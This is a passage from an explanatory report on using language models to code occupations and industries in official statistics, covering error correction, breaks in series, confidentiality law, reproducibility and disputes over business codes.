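Dependent interviewing only partly solves the problem, because people who report a new employer or new duties are still coded from scratch, as is everyone at the fifth interview, which follows a long gap. A wrong code also stays with a person until they are next coded from scratch. Some researchers instead discard any occupation change that comes without a change of employer. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues object that this removes real occupation changes within a firm and keeps false ones among people who changed firms.

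False moves can also distort a trend. For example, if true mobility fell from 10 to 8 percent while the rate of false moves among people who stayed rose from 12 to 15 percent, measured mobility would rise from about 21 to 22 percent. *The Rise in Occupational Coding Mismatches and Occupational Mobility, 1991–2020* (2025) examines factors associated with a growing number of mismatches in American data.

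A language model that always gives the same text the same code would remove the false job changes caused by inconsistent coders, but others would remain because people may describe an unchanged job differently the next time, as in the English survey that interviewed them twice. One possible remedy is to show the model both years' descriptions and ask whether they could refer to the same job. An agency would have to test this on people who really did change jobs, because a model that matches descriptions too readily would hide real changes.

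### Comparisons between groups

Researchers use occupation codes to compare groups of workers on pay, health and other outcomes, and wrong codes usually make the groups look more alike. In the example where the category holds 25 percent of workers, 84.2 percent of the workers the program puts in the category belong there (20 ÷ 23.75), as do 6.6 percent of the workers it puts elsewhere (5 ÷ 76.25). If the true pay gap between workers who belong in the category and those who don't is $1,000 a month, the measured gap is about $1,000 × (0.842 − 0.066), or $776.

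This assumes that the errors have nothing to do with pay. If the program mistakes well-paid bookkeepers for accountants but codes badly paid ones correctly, the error in the measured pay gap between the two occupations will depend on who was miscoded, and the gap may even be too large. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) warns that even highly accurate classifiers can make the results of later analysis misleading, and its literature review finds that communication researchers largely ignore the problem.

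Two 2026 studies, neither of them on occupations, tested how much language models' codes change researchers' conclusions. *High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria 2026) compared eight models with human coders on 3,200 answers from a study of people's social networks, where one answer could have several themes. For individual themes, the models agreed with the human consensus on 82 to 97 percent of answers, but high agreement is easy to reach for rare themes, as it was for rare exposures in the AsiaLymph test. The models also assigned 67 percent more themes per answer than the humans did. They agreed less with the humans for some demographic groups, and part of that gap remained after Soria accounted for features such as the answers' length and clarity. The best models found the same direction as the humans in about 80 percent of comparisons of themes between demographic groups, so about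 one pattern in five could mislead a researcher.

Hudde and Taflinger (2026) got a more reassuring result in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*. They had eight models and two student assistants code 1,419 young Americans' answers about dating a supporter of the other party, and used the codes to predict how people had rated dating profiles in an experiment. People coded as unwilling reacted strongly against profiles from the other party, and people coded as willing hardly reacted. The estimates were almost identical for every coder, even though the weaker models matched the researchers' codes less often than the students did.

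Both results can be right, because Hudde and Taflinger tested one strong relationship, while Soria tested many differences between groups, some of which were probably small. Hudde and Taflinger also grouped 15 codes into four broad categories for the analysis, so confusion between two reasons for being unwilling didn't affect their result. Occupation statistics include both large and small differences. A comparison of managers with labourers will probably hold if the coder changes, but a small difference between men and women in a four-digit occupation may not. The tendency to assign too many themes doesn't apply directly to occupation coding, because each job gets exactly one code.

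### Correcting a share

An agency can estimate the bias and remove it if experts code a random part of the survey without seeing the program's codes. Suppose they code 2,000 of the 7,701 records, with these results:

| | Program: in the category | Program: not in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: in the category | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Experts: not in it | 75 | 1,425 | 1,500 |
| Total | 475 | 1,525 | 2,000 |

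Across the whole survey, the program puts 23.75 percent of workers in the category. There are three main ways to correct this figure.

**Inverting the error matrix.** The table gives a detection rate of 400 ÷ 500 = 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 75 ÷ 1,500 = 5 percent. Solving the formula for the true share gives:

true share = (published share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (0.2375 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 25 percent

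With more than two categories, the same step means inverting a matrix of the rates at which each true code turns into each published code.

In **calibration**, the agency reads the table by column. Of the workers the program puts in the category, 400 ÷ 475 = 84.2 percent belong there. Of the workers it puts elsewhere, 100 ÷ 1,525 = 6.6 percent belong in the category. Applying these rates to the whole survey gives 0.2375 × 0.842 + 0.7625 × 0.066 = 25 percent.

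Prediction-powered inference uses a sample coded by experts to correct the program's figure. The experts put 500 of the 2,000 workers in the category and the program put 475 there, so the program is short by 25 ÷ 2,000, or 1.25 percentage points. Adding this to the program's 23.75 percent gives 25 percent. The same method works for averages and regressions. If the program codes badly, the confidence interval gets wider but remains valid.

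The methods give the same result here because the invented sample matches the population exactly. In practice they differ in how much random error they add and in how well they work the next year. The table assumes that the true share rises to 27 percent that year, the program's two error rates stay the same, and the agency reuses the first year's expert codes. The last column combines bias and random error, assuming simple random sampling.

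| Method | Year 1 (truth: 25%) | Year 2 (truth: 27%) | Typical error in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's count, uncorrected | 23.75% | 25.25% | 1.3 points |
| Experts' 2,000 records alone | 25% | none | 1.0 points |
| Inverted error matrix | 25% | 27% | 0.9 points |
| Calibration | 25% | 26.2% | 0.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25% | 26.5% | 0.8 points |

Calibration is best within a single year. Experts working alone would have to code about 3,500 records to match its accuracy, so the program's 7,701 codes save them from coding about 1,500 records. The program's uncorrected count is less accurate than the experts' 2,000 records alone, even though it covers almost four times as many people.

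Inverting the matrix works badly with a poor program, because the correction divides by the difference between how often the program assigns a category to records that belong in it and how often it assigns it to records that don't. Kloos and colleagues consider a category that covers half the population, a program that is right for 70 percent of the records in it and 60 percent of the rest, and 1,000 expert-coded records. The typical error is 5.0 points whether or not the agency inverts the matrix. Calibration reduces it to 1.5 points, barely better than the 1.6 points from the expert codes alone.

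The ranking changes over time. Calibration with old expert codes shows only 1.2 points of the 2-point rise, less than the uncorrected count. It assumes that the share of workers coded outside the category who belong in it is still 6.6 percent, although that share grows when the category grows. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, prove that a larger expert sample doesn't reduce this bias. They advise against calibration for time series unless the agency has new training and test data for each period.

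Inversion stays accurate in the second year because it relies only on the detection and false-positive rates, which don't depend on the size of the category. But it assumes these rates remain stable, which is reasonable from one quarter to the next as long as people with the same job keep describing it in the same way. A new question, model or kind of job can change the rates, and the agency won't notice without new expert codes.

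### What the corrections cannot do

Correcting figures for detailed codes takes far more data. A full error matrix for ISCO-08 has 436 × 436 cells, or about 190,000, which is too many to fill with 2,000 records. Calibration and prediction-powered inference can correct one occupation at a time, but the expert sample still has too few people in rare occupations. Inverting the error matrix can also produce impossible results for small categories. Suppose a category has a true share of 1 percent, a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The program then publishes a share of about 1.3 percent. If a test sample of 300 contains four false positives, the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the published share, and the corrected share is below zero.

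A correction for the whole country may also be wrong for a part of it. If the program detects 90 percent of the category's workers in cities and 60 percent in villages, correcting both with a single national rate will make the urban share too high and the rural share too low. The agency would need enough expert codes in each area to estimate separate rates. An agency that already audits accepted codes can use that audit if it weights the records properly and adds the records that went to clerks.

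The most basic limit on correcting published figures for coding errors is the accuracy of the experts' codes. According to *Misclassification bias in statistical learning*, a thesis published by Statistics Netherlands, correction requires a test set with perfect information about the true categories. No such set exists for occupations, where trained coders often disagree. The corrected figure is therefore an estimate of what the agency would have published if its experts had coded every record. If the experts always code a vague answer about selling meat as a market stall, the corrected figures will still include too many market stalls.

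### Breaks in a series

When an agency changes its coder, its coding errors change too, so the published figures jump. If Zambia had published the interviewers' codes up to 2021 and GPT-5 mini's codes for 2022, the share of services and sales workers would have seemed to rise by about 5 percentage points in a year, and four fifths of managers would have seemed to disappear. Any real change in those groups would have been mixed in with the effect of changing coders.

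A parallel run, in which the old and new coders both code the same records for a time, can separate the two. Because the people and their answers are identical, any difference between the two sets of figures comes from the coding. Using the same records also makes the estimate precise. For services and sales workers in Zambia, the gap of 5.1 points has a standard error of only 0.4. A parallel run should last a full year, because farm work and other seasonal jobs change the mix of answers. It should also include expert codes for a random sample, since the gap between two coders doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

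The agency can then adjust the old figures, but the result depends on the method. If the interviewers' codes gave services and sales workers 20 percent in an earlier year, adding the 5.1-point gap makes it 25.1 percent, while scaling by 32.8 ÷ 27.7 makes it 23.7 percent. Neither method is reliable far back in time, because the size of the gap depends on the true share, as the first formula implies. Recoding the old answers with the new system avoids having to choose between them. This was too expensive with clerks, but the cheapest model in the Zambian test cost about $1 per 1,000 records, so an agency can afford to recode decades of surveys if it has kept the original text. The old answers may be shorter than new ones, though, so the error rates may differ.

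ONS changed its occupation classification and the way of applying it at the same time. Users expected the new SOC to cause a jump in the figures for detailed occupations, which may have helped the coding fault go unnoticed. The fault began in January 2021, and ONS announced it in July 2022. Errors in occupation codes also spread to other statistics, because ONS uses the occupation groups from the Labour Force Survey as weights in its survey of earnings, although it expected the effect to be minimal. ONS twice postponed the corrected survey data and scheduled them for July 2023, two and a half years after the first faulty interviews (ONS, 2023).

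## Confidentiality, repeatability and accountability in production

A coding system can be accurate enough for published figures and still be unfit for daily use in a statistical office. Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' computers. To use one, an agency has to send the developer respondents' descriptions of their jobs, which the agency promised to keep confidential.

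### What statistical law allows

In the United States, the main rule is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. When an agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes, its officers, employees and agents may use it only for those purposes. Any of them who wilfully discloses it to someone not entitled to see it faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

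An agency can make outsiders its agents by contract, so the law doesn't rule out a vendor. But the definition of an agent fits an online service poorly, because an agent is an individual, such as a contractor's employee, who works under the control of an agency official or maintains the systems that hold the data, and who has agreed in writing to obey the confidentiality laws. An agency would therefore have to find out which of the vendor's staff could read the answers, including in logs and backups, and get their written agreement. The contract should also forbid the vendor to train its own models on the answers, since improving a commercial product is hardly a statistical purpose. The Census Bureau is also bound by a stricter rule in Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which lets only sworn officers and employees examine individual reports, although the Bureau can give outside individuals a special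 sworn status.

Removing names from the file is not enough to protect confidentiality, because CIPSEA covers any information from which somebody could reasonably infer who the respondent is, directly or indirectly. A job title and the name of a small employer often identify someone. A village school, for example, has only one head teacher. The answers that most need a strong model are also the riskiest to send, because long and unusual answers are both hard to code and easy to trace to a person. A dictionary can already code a common answer such as "taxi driver", which identifies nobody.

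British law is less restrictive. Under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, the Statistics Board, which ONS is part of, may disclose information to its service providers if it considers this necessary or appropriate. The ban on further disclosure then applies to the recipient too, and a breach can lead to up to two years in prison. This would allow ONS to send survey answers to Google, whose Gemini model it used in the Survey Assist prototype, as long as it could justify the disclosure.

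The European Union's 2009 regulation on statistics, published on EUR-Lex, restricts confidential data to statistical use and requires national institutes to take all necessary technical and organisational measures to protect them. Contractors working at Eurostat may access these data only in exceptional cases. National institutes must also follow their own country's law, as GDPR.eu's *Recital 163 Production of European and national statistics* confirms. The EU amended the regulation in 2015 and 2024, so an agency needs to check the current text and its national statistics act before signing a contract with a vendor.

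### What self-hosting costs in accuracy

An agency can instead download an open model and run it on computers it controls, which is called self-hosting. The agency can rent these computers. Statistics Norway, for example, rents computing power from Google but manages the models itself in a closed environment.

Statistics Norway's tests show how much accuracy an agency can lose this way. Its household budget survey asks people to scan their receipts, and the agency gives each purchase one of about 300 codes from COICOP, the international classification of household spending. Two human coders agree on roughly 90 percent of items, so the agency wants 90 percent accuracy before it stops coding manually.

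| Set-up | Who runs the model | Correct codes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, one level of the classification at a time | OpenAI | over 90% | 200 scanned and 200 typed items |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini, with the whole classification in the prompt | OpenAI | about 90% | several hundred items |
| Search, then a model with 6 to 8 billion parameters | Statistics Norway | 31 to 38% (calculated) | 600 scanned items |
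| BERT-type classifier trained on coded receipts | Statistics Norway | 77 to 81% | about 1,560 scanned items |

The third row is the product of two shares. The search put the right code among six candidates for 54 percent of the items, and when it did, the three small models picked it 58 to 71 percent of the time. The small models needed the search because they stopped giving sensible answers when the prompt listed more than a few dozen codes. ChatGPT-4o-mini handled all 500 or so lines of the classification.

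Self-hosting explains only part of the loss of more than 50 points, so the loss is a weaker argument for a vendor's model than it appears. The tests used different items, and scanned text often contains errors. On 200 items with such errors, ChatGPT-4 did only moderately well, but it reached 94 percent after somebody corrected the text. The classifier in the last row also ran in-house and was only about 10 points behind ChatGPT, although it needed some 6,200 coded items for training. The office's computers could also run only the small models at the time. *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026) reports that larger open models and a search tuned on coded examples have since brought significant improvements.

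The Zambian test suggests a smaller loss for occupation and industry codes. Llama 3.1 70B, the only open model tested, was about a year older than GPT-5 mini. It scored within 1 point of GPT-5 mini on occupation and 8 points lower on industry.

Statistics Norway is also considering whether respondents would agree to let it send their purchases to a commercial model. It would pool items from many households, with nothing to link them to a person. That may protect privacy for items such as "apple juice 1L", although scanned receipts occasionally contain sensitive details. It would be less effective for job descriptions, because they describe the respondent.

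### Why the same answer gets different codes

Many systems let the language model pick at random in proportion to its probabilities, which gives more varied text but also more varied codes. Take the probabilities from the earlier example of the person who sells meat: 55 percent for a butcher's shop (4721), 33 percent for a grocery (4711) and 12 percent for a stall (4781). The chance that two runs give the same code is:

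0.55² + 0.33² + 0.12² = 0.43

If a labour survey interviewed 1,000 such people twice and each gave the same answer both times, about 570 would appear to have changed industry.

The usual remedy is to switch off the random choice, so that the model always picks the most probable code. Whether this improves the figures depends on their use. Suppose the probabilities are accurate, so that 550 of the 1,000 work in butcher's shops, 330 in groceries and 120 at stalls. Always picking 4721 is right for 55 percent of the records but puts all 1,000 in butcher's shops. Random picks that follow the probabilities are right for only 43 percent of the records but get the three totals about right. An agency that only publishes totals could therefore draw a code for each record at random once and store it, provided it has checked that the probabilities are accurate. In a register, the most probable code is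 better, because the accuracy of each record matters.

Even when a model doesn't choose codes at random, two runs can differ slightly. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which code the model picks when two have nearly equal probabilities.

Changes to the model have larger effects. A vendor can update or withdraw a model when it chooses, and a better model can introduce new mistakes while correcting old ones. In Zambia, switching from GPT-5 Nano to the more accurate GPT-5 mini would have corrected about 60 of the 1,000 industry codes and made about 27 correct ones wrong.

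In a retrieval system, the embedding model can change too. Different embedding models produce numbers that aren't comparable, so the agency has to recompute the embeddings of the whole classification. The new search will then return different candidates for some answers, which can change the final code even if the language model stays the same. In *Can Large Language Models Advance Occupational Coding?*, Kononykhina and Schierholz (2025) sometimes found "embedding drift" when they compared embeddings with the older coding tool OccuCoDe, and they consider it a risk to reproducibility.

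They also found that the results changed with capitalization and with the male or female form of a job title. A perfectly repeatable system would still have this fault, because it would treat the two versions differently every time. An agency can reduce it by converting all texts to lower case before computing embeddings and by including both the male and female forms of each title in the index.

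### Fixed versions, stored outputs and a reference set

An agency that has downloaded an open model has a file that nobody else can alter or withdraw. An agency that uses a vendor's model can ask for a dated version, but the vendor decides how long to offer it. The embedding model, classification texts, prompt, threshold and software also need fixed versions, since a change to any of them can change the codes assigned.

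Fixed versions also eventually need replacing. The developers of fastText, the library behind Insee's first machine-learning coder, archived it in March 2024, according to Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning*. Insee began to replace it in 2025 because an unmaintained library may stop working with newer software. An old model doesn't become less accurate on the same kind of answers when better models come out, so an agency can choose when to replace it, but it has to plan for the change.

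An agency that stores model outputs can rebuild any published table without running the model again, even if the model is no longer available. For each record, it should keep the respondent's answer, the candidate list, the model's full response, the final code, and the versions and date. It can also reuse a stored code when a new record has exactly the same text in every field, which removes random differences between identical answers at no cost. The agency must stop reusing these codes when the classification changes. If a stored code is wrong, one correction fixes every record that uses it.

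The third safeguard is a fixed reference set of a few thousand records with expert codes. The agency runs it through the system before each change goes live, even a small change to the prompt. The test should measure how many codes changed as well as the accuracy. In the Zambian example, the accuracy alone would show a gain of 3 points but not the 27 new mistakes. If many of the changed codes fall in a few categories, the agency needs a parallel run before it publishes them. Running the same set regularly, as ONS plans to do for Survey Assist, also reveals changes that a vendor hasn't announced, as long as the model's random choice is turned off.

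### What an agency has to publish

The best-known guide for choosing such systems is *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body that also coordinates work on statistical methods. The book's quality framework for statistical algorithms has five criteria: accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness.

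The framework applies to intermediate products such as codes, and agencies are meant to use it together with their existing rules for the finished statistics. The criteria can conflict, as they did when Insee gained 3 points of accuracy from a vote that included a very slow run. Confidentiality isn't one of the five criteria, so a vendor's model could do best on all of them and still be illegal to use. The Living Library's *Responsible AI for official statistics framework* summarises a later UNECE framework on responsible AI, which adds principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency.

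Binding rules and codes of practice are more general. The United Nations' principles of official statistics, which appear in the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021), require agencies to present information on their sources, methods and procedures so that people can interpret the data correctly. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2007)625*, EU law requires practices that are transparent to users and survey respondents. It also requires member states to send Eurostat reports on the quality of their data, and Eurostat to publish its own quality reports. The European Statistics Code of Practice builds on the same principles. CIPSEA requires American agencies to conduct credible, accurate and objective statistical work.

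None of these provisions mentions prompts or model versions, so agencies have to work out what transparency means for a language model. To judge a table, a user would need at least:

- the model and its version, the dates of use and the edition of the classification
- the coding rate, and how many of the accepted codes people later checked
- the error rate, with a definition of an error and an account of who assigned the reference codes
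- the effect on each category of the switch to the new system

Published documentation is often incomplete or inconsistent. The Census Bureau's account of its new autocoder doesn't define its 6 percent error rate, and Insee's documents give conflicting accounts of which models it tested. Publishing the prompt would also help, because it contains coding conventions that others could challenge. For example, a defence ministry that read the Zambian prompt could object to the rule that treats "soldier", with no further detail, as a commissioned officer. ONS has at least described Survey Assist in the British register of algorithmic tools before using it in a live survey.

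### When a firm disputes its code

A survey respondent never learns which code an agency assigned, and the code has no consequences for that person. CIPSEA forbids using identifiable answers in ways that affect a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits. Nobody outside the agency can notice a wrong code, so the agency has to find errors through its own audits.

Business registers are different because firms can see their codes. When France changes its industry classification in January 2027, Insee will give new codes to 17 million businesses, establishments and other organisations. The Ministère de l'économie's *Circulaire du 18 novembre 2025* (2025), a letter from the minister to the rest of the government, warns that disputes may follow. If 5 percent of the codes were wrong, 850,000 units would be affected.

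Since January 2026, a firm can look up its future code on Insee's register website with its identification number. If the code seems wrong, the owner can log in and request a change, or use a paper form if they have no account. Insee handles online requests in less than 24 hours, according to Entreprendre Service Public's *Check out your future APE code now!* (2026). The old code stays in force until the end of 2026, so firms have a year to object before the new one takes effect.

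Insee's leaflet for firms, *Un nouveau code APE pour votre entreprise en 2027*, explains that the letter at the end of a new code always differs from the letters in the old list. Port cargo handling, for example, moves from 52.24A to 52.24G, which doesn't exist in the old list. A simple lookup can therefore detect when a language model has used the old edition, but this doesn't work for ISCO codes that changed their meaning.

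The French code creates no legal rights or obligations by itself, and courts treat it as a presumption, not as proof, that a firm belongs to an industry. The ministry's reasons are that Insee assigns the code for statistical purposes, relies mainly on what firms declare and has no power to check each declaration, and that a single code can't describe a firm with several activities. The circular therefore advises officials who draft new rules to describe the activities they mean instead of just listing codes. An authority that uses the code for anything other than statistics is responsible for the result.

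In practice, the industry code is used for more than statistics. Tax offices and licensing authorities use it, as Masson notes, and it appears on payslips and on the official extract that proves a company's registration. In *Instabilité des nomenclatures NAF et réforme du KBIS*, a written question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament warned that a new code could cause firms to lose industry subsidies. The government replied that the code is purely statistical, but acknowledged that many public and private bodies refer to it.

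Disputes correct individual codes but can make a table less accurate. Suppose 1,000 firms that belong in a subsidised industry have a code outside it, and 1,000 firms that don't belong there have its code. The errors cancel, so the industry's total is right. If 300 of the excluded firms successfully contest their codes and none of the wrongly included ones complain, the table will show 300 too many firms in the industry. An agency should therefore use each successful objection as a reason to look for the same mistake in other records, including mistakes that benefit the firm. Staff can do this with stored outputs by searching for similar descriptions and checking which candidate codes the model had and which it chose.

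### How Statistics Netherlands decided

*How to cope with innovation and the pace of change* (Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel, 2025) describes how Statistics Netherlands approached these conditions after it began studying language models in September 2023. That December, the Dutch government took the position that public bodies should in principle not use services such as ChatGPT without a contract, because these generally can't show that they comply with privacy and copyright law. Statistics Netherlands then limited its research to open models on its own computers, with no outside connection. This settled the privacy question before any project started, but it meant using weaker models. The best open model in December 2023 ranked seventh on a public leaderboard, and six months later it had dropped 90 places. The team couldn't tell whether the commercial models would do significantly better on the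 office's own tasks.

The office first planned separate rules for each type of use, but too many projects did not fit clearly into one type, so it wrote general guidelines. It recommended a chat assistant for all employees after a trial with 50 people, and a programming assistant after a trial with 20. It considered the chat assistant safe for wide use because a person has to type each request and take responsibility for the answer.

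It treated automatic coding much more cautiously. Only a small group of experienced data scientists has tested models on tasks such as assigning industry codes to descriptions in the business register, and none of this work has reached production. Ponsen and colleagues explain this caution by saying that such a system could directly affect the statistics. They expect any use of AI to meet the European Statistics Code of Practice, as any other method must.

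The distinction between the two uses is sensible, but having a person involved offers less protection than the distinction implies. The online workers whom Beck and colleagues tested missed most errors of definition. An office that let clerks ask a chat assistant for codes would face the same risk of missed errors, without the threshold, audit sample and stored outputs of an automatic system.

Statistics Netherlands calls itself a "smart follower" and has no plans to train its own language models. It has made responsible AI a theme of its research programme for the next five years, including how to validate and explain a model's output. The paper was published in November 2025, but parts of it date from June 2024, so the office's tests may have progressed since then.
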